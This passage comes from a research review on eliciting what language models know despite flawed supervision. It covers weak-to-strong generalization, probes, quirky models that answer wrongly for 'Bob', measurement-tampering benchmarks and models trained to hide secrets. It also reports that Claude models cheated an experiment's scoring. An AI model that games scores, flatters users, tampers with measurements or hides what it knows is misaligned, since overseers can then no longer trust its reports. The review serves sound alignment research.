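- an easy-to-hard probe, which learned from labelled comparisons of numbers and then had to judge the harder problems;
- combinations of these, described below.

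Prompts and probes that used the correct answers gave an upper limit. The tests used bootstrapping instead of ICM because bootstrapping takes much less compute, and they did not include any method that fine-tunes the model.

The professor's answer lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, compared with less than 5 points for the punctuation and less than 2 for the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three to the model, so an unsupervised method is most likely to find it. Cluster normalization did not noticeably help CCS or PCA with the professor's answer.

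A loss of 10 points is serious, but it doesn't mean that a method always repeated the professor. He was right only half the time, so a method that always followed him would score 50 per cent. Suppose a method scores 80 per cent without his opinion and 70 per cent with it. If it sometimes followed him and otherwise judged as before, it followed him on about a third of the questions.

The professor stands in for a human supervisor, but his answer is written in the prompt, so the model only has to read it. A human simulator has to work out what someone would conclude from the evidence, and the model might represent that conclusion less strongly than a sentence it has just read. The experiment shows that an opinion can distract these methods, but it doesn't show that they would find an unstated belief.

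The professor's answers are also unrelated to the truth, which makes it easy to see when a method follows him. Real supervisors are usually right, so a method that copied one would look like a success.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. A larger model may represent the truth more strongly, but it may also represent other people's views more strongly. "Banana" and Alice still interfered with the methods on Chinchilla, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

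### Politics and toxicity

Canavan and colleagues introduced the professor, the punctuation and the tense themselves, but two further tests used features already in the data. LIAR is a collection of statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and an unrelated one for whether it leans left or right. The prompt asked for one of the two labels.

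When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it asked about factual correctness, the same was true of every method except ensembles of PCA probes. The question in the prompt affected the results less than how strongly the model represented politics.

The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains readers' comments from a news site. The prompt asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. When it asked about explicitness, the answers from every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

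These results give stronger evidence that salience matters in ordinary text than the experiments with planted features do. But part of the LIAR result may be due to the model's lack of knowledge. Checking a politician's claim often takes specific facts that a model of this size may not know, whereas it can recognise a left-wing statement from the wording. Political leaning is also a property of the statement, so the test doesn't involve representing what any person believes.

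### Two ways to use more than one signal

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better in two ways. First, they thought that even if the most salient feature was the wrong one, the right one might be among the next hundred. They summed the scores of 128 or 256 random probes, or of the same number of PCA directions, to form an ensemble. In one version, they reversed each new probe's scores before adding them unless the probe agreed with the ensemble on more than half of the examples.

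The second approach combined unsupervised methods with labels for easy questions. One probe minimised both the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. Another version was an ensemble that gave more weight to probes that did well on the number comparisons. A probe that ranked 90 per cent of easy pairs correctly got about 55 times the weight of one that guessed.

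Neither approach was reliable. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political feature on LIAR but not the competing feature on Civil Comments. On the maths problems with a professor, rescaling the probes so that no strong direction could dominate the ensemble made the results worse.

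Even if these methods worked well against politics and toxicity, they might not remove a human simulator. A simulator feature predicts the easy labels correctly, so it keeps its full weight. The Alignment Research Center's objection to rewarding agreement among reporters also applies to an ensemble of probes.

### Rare failures and questions with no answer

The other two challenges concern the training examples. In practice, someone looking for malicious code will have many harmless examples and few harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues collected sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful file. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen harmful sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

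When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which never saw those examples, got above 75 per cent. It reached 87 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B but only 67 per cent on the 8B model. Even with equal numbers of safe and harmful examples, irrelevant features such as text length worsened the results of the unsupervised methods.

However, imbalance did not always hurt. CCS and PCA did at least as well as usual on GSM8K when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every training solution was right.

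For the last challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as ones about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give these claims middling scores. The researchers measured how much of the spread in a method's scores came from the maths. This share is 50 per cent if the maths and political scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100 per cent if the political scores bunch together near the average maths score. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60 per cent, although some ranked over 80 per cent of the maths pairs correctly.

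Some of the unsupervised methods had learned to tell maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Like the overconfident probes that Roger found, this result weakens Burns's 50/50 test, which relies on confidence to identify the model's own belief.

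## Fine-tuning experiments: weak labels and auxiliary losses

Label-free methods can find a character's opinion instead of the truth because their objective doesn't refer to the right answer. Developers usually have some labels, a few of them wrong, and use them to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower task. A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels might learn the task or learn to imitate the supervisor, including its mistakes. Researchers can measure which it does if they know the right answers and hide them from the supervisor.

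### A small model teaches a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this experiment at OpenAI, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. (In this section "Burns and colleagues" means this OpenAI group, not the researchers who proposed CCS.) For each task they trained three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct answers to half of the questions. It then labels the other half and makes mistakes.
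- The strong student is a large model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
- The strong ceiling is a second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct answers. It stands for everything the large model can do on the task.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

In one test the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which named 56.6 per cent of pictures correctly. The student reached 64.2 per cent after learning from AlexNet's labels, and the ceiling was 74.9 per cent. The student therefore recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42 per cent of the gap, which is a PGR of about 0.42. A perfect simulator of the supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and a student that used all its own knowledge would have a PGR of 1.

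Most of the experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, turned into yes-or-no questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | The confidence loss described below |
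| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of models of intermediate size, each teaching the next |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The third task is the closest to how companies train assistants, and it went worst.

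### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn what the supervisor was trying to teach without learning its mistakes. They added an auxiliary loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", w is the supervisor's probability, and h is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a prediction fits a target, and α sets the weight of the student's own prediction. Together, the two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with the target (1 − α) × w + α × h.

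Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the student gives it 0.7, and α is 0.75. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.2. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student becomes more confident in "yes" even though the supervisor's label favours "no".

The weight α starts at 0, so the student at first learns only from the supervisor's labels. It rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Burns and colleagues also set the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half of each batch of questions counts as "yes", because their datasets were balanced. Simpler losses that rewarded confidence did badly when one answer was much more common than the other. This matters for the SmartVault, where thefts are rare. Its owner would have to estimate the share of thefts from the supervisor's labels,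 and the supervisor misses clever thefts.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. When the student was not much larger than its supervisor, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

This loss might favour the truth feature because the large model has already learned a lot about sentiment, science and common sense. A few noisy labels may therefore be enough to show it which question to answer. After that, its own answer is often better than the supervisor's, and the loss lets it keep that answer.

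But the formula contains nothing about truth. Once α reaches 0.5, the combined target never favours the opposite of the student's current answer, whatever the supervisor's label. With α at 0.75, for example, a student that leans towards "yes" has a target of at least 0.75. Only what the student learns from other questions can then reverse its answer to a given one. The loss mostly strengthens the answers that the student arrived at early in training. If the student has learned to predict the supervisor by then, the loss strengthens those predictions.

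This could go wrong in the earlier example of hidden tampering, where the model puts the chance of tampering at 70 per cent and people put it at 5 per cent. Suppose the student's answer adds up the evidence from both features in log-odds. This gives a probability of about 11 per cent, which rounds to 0, or "no". The supervisor's label is 0.05, so the target is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.0125. Training therefore pushes the student further away from the true feature, which was the less confident of the two.

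### How much the students copied

The experiments give some evidence about which of these happens. Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and supervisor agreed on new questions. After plain fine-tuning, this rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 85, they agree on at least 15 wrong answers.

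The student also copied the supervisor more as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy on the chatbot task often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the data once. The student was learning to imitate the supervisor, not memorising particular examples as in ordinary overfitting, because it had not yet seen any example twice.

The confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its training labels. The choice of when to stop training also mattered less. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using the correct answers to choose the stopping point raised PGR on the language datasets by 15 points under plain fine-tuning but only about 5 under the confidence loss. So in these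 experiments the loss favoured the truth over the supervisor.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. This result is encouraging for human supervision only if human errors are also hard to fit. They may be easier, because a large language model's training text contains an enormous amount about how people go wrong and probably little about how small models do.

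Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what humans think and say, and so to copy a human supervisor more easily than their student models copied small supervisors. They write that this difference "may inflate generalization performance today". They also warn that their models had probably seen many of the tasks in training, in text written by competent people, which would make the knowledge easier to draw out. The AlexNet test avoids this second problem because its student had learned from images without labels.

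A linear probe trained on correct answers got 72 per cent of questions right on the large student model before fine-tuning, against 82 per cent for a model fully fine-tuned on correct answers. After the student was fine-tuned on the weak labels, a new probe got 78 per cent, so training on flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the activations. But training the probe requires correct answers, and someone who had those for the hard questions would not need the probe.

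### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also tested supervisors whose errors a student could easily reproduce. In the first test, the supervisor was a probe that used only some of the numbers in a model's activations on science questions, and the student was a probe that used all of them. The student could therefore imitate the supervisor exactly, and it did hardly any better. When the labels instead had the same number of errors scattered at random, the student was far more accurate than the labels.

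They then mixed the two kinds of error by adding random mistakes to the labels of a limited probe. The student recovered roughly the probe's original accuracy. It had removed the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, as the invented vault example would lead us to expect.

A second test gave the student wrong labels for the longest questions but kept the overall error rate the same. The student learned this rule much faster than it learned a small model's natural mistakes.

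The last test made it trivial to copy the supervisor. Burns and colleagues added to each question a sentence in which a speaker gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The loss still helped on several tasks, but most of its advantage was gone. The argument about early training suggests this outcome, because a student that can read the supervisor's answer in the question will probably be predicting it before the student's own opinion gets any weight.

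The opinion was in the prompt, as was the professor's answer in the experiments by Canavan and colleagues. Neither test shows what happens when a model can predict its supervisor's mistakes well but not perfectly.

### Gain and disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the student's advantage by what it is unable to copy. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and measure error as the average squared difference. Their main theorem is

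student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the student's error when measured against the supervisor's labels instead of the truth.

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the student's internal representation stays fixed, and the student learns only a simple final step that turns the representation into an answer. Second, the set of possible final steps is convex, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set, as is true of linear steps. Third, at least one step in the set gives the right answers.

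Suppose two questions both have the right answer 0. The student can give any answer to the first, but its representation allows only 0 for the second. If the supervisor answers 3 and 4, the closest the student can get is 3 and 0. In summed squares, the supervisor's error is 9 + 16 = 25, the misfit between student and supervisor is 16, and the student's error is 9, which equals 25 − 16. The student copies the supervisor's mistake on the first question but can't copy the one on the second. The general proof also treats the student's answers as the point nearest to the supervisor's within the set the student can reach, then uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem to relate the two errors to the misfit.

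Now suppose the student can express any pair of answers. It will answer 3 and 4, so its misfit will be 0 and its error will be 25. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a gain for a student that can imitate its supervisor exactly, and there is no gain if training fits the labels perfectly. A model with a feature for what its supervisor would say is such a student, because its final step can simply copy that feature. More capability helps when it lets the student express the truth, but it hurts once it also lets the student express the supervisor's mistakes.

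Charikar and colleagues found that the gain in accuracy closely matched the misfit, both in simulations and in predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. When they had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit matched the *loss* in accuracy instead. So disagreement with the supervisor is a good sign only when the student is the better of the two, and a supervisor who can't check the answers can't tell from disagreement alone whether that is the case.

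*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, the setting of most of the OpenAI experiments. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticises such theorems for assuming that the student can express the truth and for not explaining why the student usually has to be larger.

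Other theories are more specific about which mistakes a student will copy. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that a student reproduces errors that lie within the main directions of its own representation but not those outside them, however closely it fits the training labels. If people's beliefs are among the most prominent things a strong model represents, human mistakes will be the kind it copies.

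Still, a student that can copy its supervisor may not do so if it has too few labels to learn how. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses linear models and finds that, under some conditions, the student improves on its teacher only if the number of labels is within a certain range. Under other conditions, more labels help if the student is large enough. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise advises against training for too long on weak labels. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, a short training run does not converge on the right function either, because the bias in the labels remains. Stopping early also requires choosing when to stop, which was much easier in the OpenAI experiments when the correct answers were available.

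### Replications and new methods

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 (8 billion) as the student. It tried 25 language datasets and excluded four on which every model was nearly perfect. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

The confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, who also saw little effect at about this size. Two other changes to the loss did no better, and neither did training a new student on the first student's answers, which might have been expected to filter out more of the supervisor's mistakes.

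EleutherAI uses prior probability to explain whether a student learns the truth or imitates its supervisor. The student starts with a higher prior on the truth, but the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits, which also explain the mistakes. On this view, the student imitates the supervisor if there are enough labels or if it also has a high prior on the supervisor's habits. EleutherAI also notes that a student retrained many times on its own answers might drift toward whatever is most salient to it, whether or not that relates to the task. The same concern applies to the confidence loss, which also trains a student on its own answers.

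Much of the later work tries to remove bad labels. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping just the 5 to 20 per cent of labels that the supervisor was surest of, which helped only when the labels were very poor, about 60 per cent correct. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, point out that the questions with wrong labels tend to be the useful ones, and that removing them leaves a student that generalises poorly to hard questions. Their two-stage method improves the questions as well as the labels, and reached a PGR of up to 100 per cent for some models on maths problems.

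Training on easy questions may not be enough. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than a model without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that learns to predict which of the supervisor's labels are correct. It notes that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student's training when the new questions differ from the old ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This suits a student whose confidence follows the truth, but it has the same weakness as the confidence loss if the student is a confident simulator. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) lists several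 other methods derived from the confidence loss, including one that adjusts the balance between student and supervisor during training.

AI systems have achieved the highest score so far. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its researchers had spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. A team of Claude models then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. But Anthropic found that the models had cheated the scoring in ways the researchers did not foresee. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the gains disappeared when the company tried the result in production.

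PGR can't be calculated without the right answers, so all these scores depend on somebody knowing them. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model happens to generalise as we want, someone has to confirm it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### Telling the model who is judging

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the flawed feedback and describe its flaws to the model. Each training prompt includes a label describing the kind of evaluator that will judge the answer. After training, the developers give the model a label that never appeared in training, describing an ideal evaluator, and hope that the model will behave accordingly.

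Their first experiment concerned political even-handedness. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on answers written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the point of view in each prompt. They then tested it with a new label, "unbiased". For comparison, they trained one model on the same answers without labels and another with the labels shuffled so that they no longer matched the answers.

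The second experiment was about sycophancy, or agreeing with the user. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage. Calling a right answer wrong earned nothing. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned *s* points, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and rose with the labelled suggestibility. In the test, the label was set to 0 per cent.

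| Per cent | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Model before this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed answers on politics | 49.8 | 49.4 | 64.8 | 82.0 |
| False agreement with the user's sum | 47.9 | 47.6 | 21.6 | 47.4 |
| Accuracy on the sums | 51.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 52.6 |

Correct labels clearly helped, and the test with shuffled labels showed that the extra text alone did not. On politics, though, the original model was more even-handed than any of the trained ones, but it also refused to answer more often. Biased training lowered the unlabelled model's score by 32 points, and the labels recovered 15 of them. Harris and colleagues treat the figures as a rough guide because a Claude model graded the answers and a closely related one had written the training data.

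The arithmetic result is an average of nine training runs with very different outcomes. Six learned to follow the label, and three stayed sycophantic.

The scoring rule explains why labels could make such a difference. Since *s* averages 1, a model without labels scores as well on average by always agreeing as by telling the truth. A model that can read the label does best to tell the truth when *s* is below 1 and to agree when it is above. *s* is below 1 for labels below 67 per cent. The training labels ran from 33 to 100 per cent, so about half of them came with feedback that favoured the truth. A label of 0 per cent only extended a trend the model had already seen. The "unbiased" label was also easy to generalise to, since it lies between the progressive and conservative ones.

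### Whether an ideal evaluator's answer is the truth

Friedl and colleagues proved that a capable enough agent gives its evaluator's answer when the evaluator's mistakes are learnable. Evaluation-conditioned training leaves this behavior in place and changes which evaluator the agent simulates. The model that Harris and colleagues trained this way learned to give the answer that the described evaluator would reward. When they varied the label describing the evaluator at test time, the model agreed with wrong sums more often the more suggestible the described evaluator was.

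If the model treats the ideal evaluator as always right, simulating that evaluator is the same as reporting what the model believes. A model that puts the chance of tampering at 70 per cent must also put the chance that this evaluator would report tampering at 70 per cent, because it can predict the verdict only from its own belief.

But training doesn't determine how the model interprets the label. If we train a vault's reporter with labels such as "the evaluator has one camera", "three cameras" and "ten cameras", then ask it to answer for an evaluator who sees everything, it could answer with the facts. It could also answer as a person with a very large number of cameras would, and a plan that fools every camera would fool that person too. Both interpretations fit the training data equally well, as the translator and the simulator did in the original problem.

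Harris and colleagues discuss a version of this objection. A model might treat the label as a clue to the real evaluator, use what it has learned about the people who actually give such feedback, and ignore a standard that no real evaluator meets. They think the model will take the label at face value to some extent, but they are unsure.

They also accept that a label may describe the evaluator wrongly, but argue that it is easier to describe how one gives feedback than to give feedback that is always right. This seems correct for many errors. The vault's owner knows that she is judging from a single camera, even if she can't tell which recordings are fake. Such descriptions help much less where people lack the concept they would need, as with the attack that exploits an unknown fact about transistors. There, the owner could say only that she may have blind spots.

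The experiments don't test these harder cases. Even-handedness isn't a matter of fact, and in the arithmetic task the designers knew exactly what was wrong with the feedback and quantified it. A more informative test would use several supervisors who all share a blind spot that the model doesn't have and that no label mentions, then check whether the label for an ideal evaluator gets the model to correctly answer questions affected by that blind spot.

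## Models built to know one thing and say another

To tell whether a student model that copies its supervisor's mistakes knows better, experimenters must know what the student knows. One way to be sure is to train both the knowledge and the error into it. Researchers fine-tune a model to answer some prompts correctly and others wrongly, depending on a condition they choose. They then apply a probe to the model's activations on the prompts it answers wrongly, and check whether the probe finds the right answer or the one the model gives.

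### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They used 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. Three are about cities, three come from standard tests of science, sentiment and logical inference, one is about who wrote a book, and five are arithmetic.

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. Every prompt names a character, and the model learns to answer correctly when the name is Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it is Bob. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 123 + 456 = 679 and rejects 579. Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers according to whether it lies east of Greenwich. The fine-tuning method changes the weights only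 slightly, so the models should have kept most of what they had learned before.

Before running the experiments, they considered three ways a model might store what each character knows. If the knowledge is context-dependent, the model represents a character's answers only when that character is in the prompt, so nobody could read off the truth while Bob is answering. If it is context-independent, the model always represents both Alice's answers and Bob's. Under what they call the chameleon hypothesis, the model always represents one central set of answers, either the truth or the views of some typical character, and adjusts them to suit whoever is speaking.

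To find out, they trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. The right answer and the model's answer can differ in Bob's prompts.

### What the probes recovered

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, they then calculated how much of the gap between two reference scores the probe recovers. The lower score comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the upper score comes from a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts.

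In the hardest test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way up the gap from 0.53 to 0.87.

| Share of the gap recovered, per cent | Alice's questions to Bob's | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 |
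| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85 | 72 |
| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 |
| Difference in means | 76 | 69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73 | 60 |
| CCS | 66 | 54 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66 | 54 |

The first five probes use labels, and the last two don't. (A difference-in-means probe points from the average activation of the false examples to the average of the true ones.) The results are averages over datasets, and they were much worse on some. On the science questions, the best method overall recovered only 40 per cent of the gap. On the datasets about capital cities and book authors, the models barely learned Bob's mistakes, so there was hardly any gap to recover.

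Training the unlabelled methods on all the prompts, including Bob's, cut CCS from 54 to 15 per cent and PCA from 54 to 36, even though being able to use prompts without trustworthy labels should be an advantage. These methods were also sensitive to wording. When Mistral 7B received the questions in a mixture of wordings instead of a single template, CCS fell from 67 per cent to about zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83. Ending every prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back up to 52.

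The reverse experiment may be more relevant to human simulators. Probes trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers did not switch to predicting the model's output on Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues interpret the two experiments together as evidence for context-independent knowledge. If they are right, a quirky model has both a feature for the truth and one for what somebody else would say, as Burns expected of GPT-n.

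### Why the layer matters

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and Mallen and colleagues trained a separate probe on each. Probes on early layers picked up little signal of any kind. Probes on middle layers carried over well from Alice to Bob. On later layers, some probes started to report the answer the model was about to give.

The model may work out the facts first and then turn them into the speaker's answer. The last layers have to produce the next word, which in Bob's prompts is often wrong. The truth is still present in the last layer, though. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained there on Bob's prompts, with the right answers as labels, scored 0.862, against 0.867 in Alice's prompts. The model's upcoming answer seems to have become so prominent in that layer that a probe trained on Alice's prompts picks it up first. Choosing a middle layer helps because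 the upcoming answer is not yet prominent there.

They turned this into a rule that someone without labels for Bob's prompts could use. It picks the earliest layer where a probe, tested on the kind of prompt it was trained on, gets at least 95 per cent of the best layer's margin over guessing. If guessing scores 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88. The labelled probes depend on a good choice of layer. CCS and PCA rarely switched to following the model's output at any layer, which is their main attraction, but they were less accurate to begin with.

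It is less clear that the model uses the directions the probes found. Mallen and colleagues reflected the model's activations across each probe's direction, and this changed the model's answers much more for the difference-in-means probe than for the others. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where that probe was most reliable.

### Detecting Bob without reading his mind

Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach the Alignment Research Center later favoured. They described the normal pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new examples fell from it. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

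A detector could get a perfect score on this test just by noticing the name, as EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out. To prevent this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names that the model treats like Alice and 16 that it treats like Bob, with no overlap between the names in the detector's training data and those in the test. Detection got worse on most tasks, often much worse. With Llama 3.1 8B, average scores were still 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic but only 0.42 to 0.53 on the other tasks. The model hadn't properly learned Bob's behaviour on some of those other tasks, but the detectors also failed on two where it had.

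The probes don't have this loophole, because a probe trained on Alice's prompts sees only one name and has to tell true from false.

### A vault written in Python

Bob's rule doesn't reproduce the tie in the SmartVault. It gives wrong answers even on easy questions, so a probe that followed it would fail on Alice's easy labels. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets where the tie is exact.

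Each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted ones, the measurements may all be positive even though the outcome didn't happen. The task is to tell real successes from faked ones without correct labels for the untrusted examples.

In the dataset modelled on the SmartVault, each example is a short Python program that puts a diamond in a vault and then runs some code for a protector and a robber. In place of cameras, three print statements give the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's text description contains the word "Diamond". In one faked success, the protector's code rigs the shine and the description, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. Trusted programs use only 29 simple kinds of action, none of which can fool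 the measurements. Untrusted programs also use 76 harder kinds.

| Dataset | What the detector has to decide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target, or only fool the auditor? | Probing for tampering did best, but far from perfectly |
| Text properties | Did a given condition trigger the edits to a text, or did others produce similar ones? | Probing for tampering did best, well short of the ceiling |
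| Function correctness | Is a program correct, or does it only pass the listed tests? | Simple baselines beat the special methods, and all were poor |

The ceiling is the performance of a model trained on the correct labels. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that no method came close to it in the diamond results, but in their summary of the datasets they write that four did.

One baseline, the basic strategy of Christiano and colleagues, is to fine-tune a model on the trusted examples and hope that it generalises. On the stories, probes trained on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank faked successes above real ones.

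### How to tell a real success from a faked one

All the probing methods start from a model that has learned to predict the measurements, much like the predictor in the SmartVault. Probing for tampering uses the untrusted examples where the measurements disagree. Something like tampering must have partly failed in these cases, so a probe trained to recognise them may also recognise tampering that succeeded. Another probe, for what Roger and colleagues call dirtiness, learns to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that the faked successes look strangest.

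The most interesting method for human simulators is probing after concept erasure (PACE). It finds the direction in the activations that separates apparent successes from apparent failures in the untrusted examples, removes that direction, and then trains a probe on the trusted examples.

Suppose the model stores two values for each program. The first is 1 if the measurements all look good and −1 if they don't, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it isn't. A real success is (1, 1), a faked one is (1, −1), and an obvious theft is (−1, −1). The trusted examples contain only real successes and obvious thefts, so either value alone separates them perfectly.

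If a fifth of the apparent successes in the untrusted examples are fakes, as in the diamond dataset, the average apparent success is (1, 0.6), the average failure is (−1, −1), and the direction between them is (2, 1.6). Removing that direction leaves only the combination *second value − 0.8 × first value*, which is 0.2 for a real success, −0.2 for an obvious theft and −1.8 for a fake. A probe that learns to separate 0.2 from −0.2 on the trusted examples will put the fakes on the same side as the thefts.

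If a share *p* of the apparent successes are fakes, the real successes end up at *p* and the thefts at −*p*. With no fakes, both would be at 0 and the probe would have nothing to learn from. This fits a result on the diamond data, where PACE beat the other methods when fakes were common relative to real successes but not when they were rare.

PACE requires only the measurement results for the untrusted examples, so it works without the truth about them. The owner of a vault can find out what people would say about any footage, so she could look for the simulator feature the same way and erase it. Erasing the feature would help only if the model also represents the truth separately and her footage included enough successful tampering.

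*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post announcing the work, guesses that measurement tampering is "the most important and tractable class of ELK problems". One reader objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks we want AI systems to do. The objection applies most strongly to probing for tampering. That method needs tampering to fail sometimes and leave the measurements in disagreement, and a human's single overall judgement has no separate measurements to disagree.

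A later paper, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case*, relates the benchmark to weak-to-strong generalization by treating the measurements as the weak labels. *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) trains several models that all fit the trusted data but are rewarded for disagreeing confidently on other data, and it reports strong results on the tampering benchmark. This is one way to get both the translator and the simulator, but someone still has to choose between them.

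### Models with secrets

More recently, researchers have trained models to hide what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without using it, as in the game Taboo. The word did not appear in the model's training data, so the model had to infer it.

The same group added two more kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but never reveals the instruction. The other gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tries to guess the secret.

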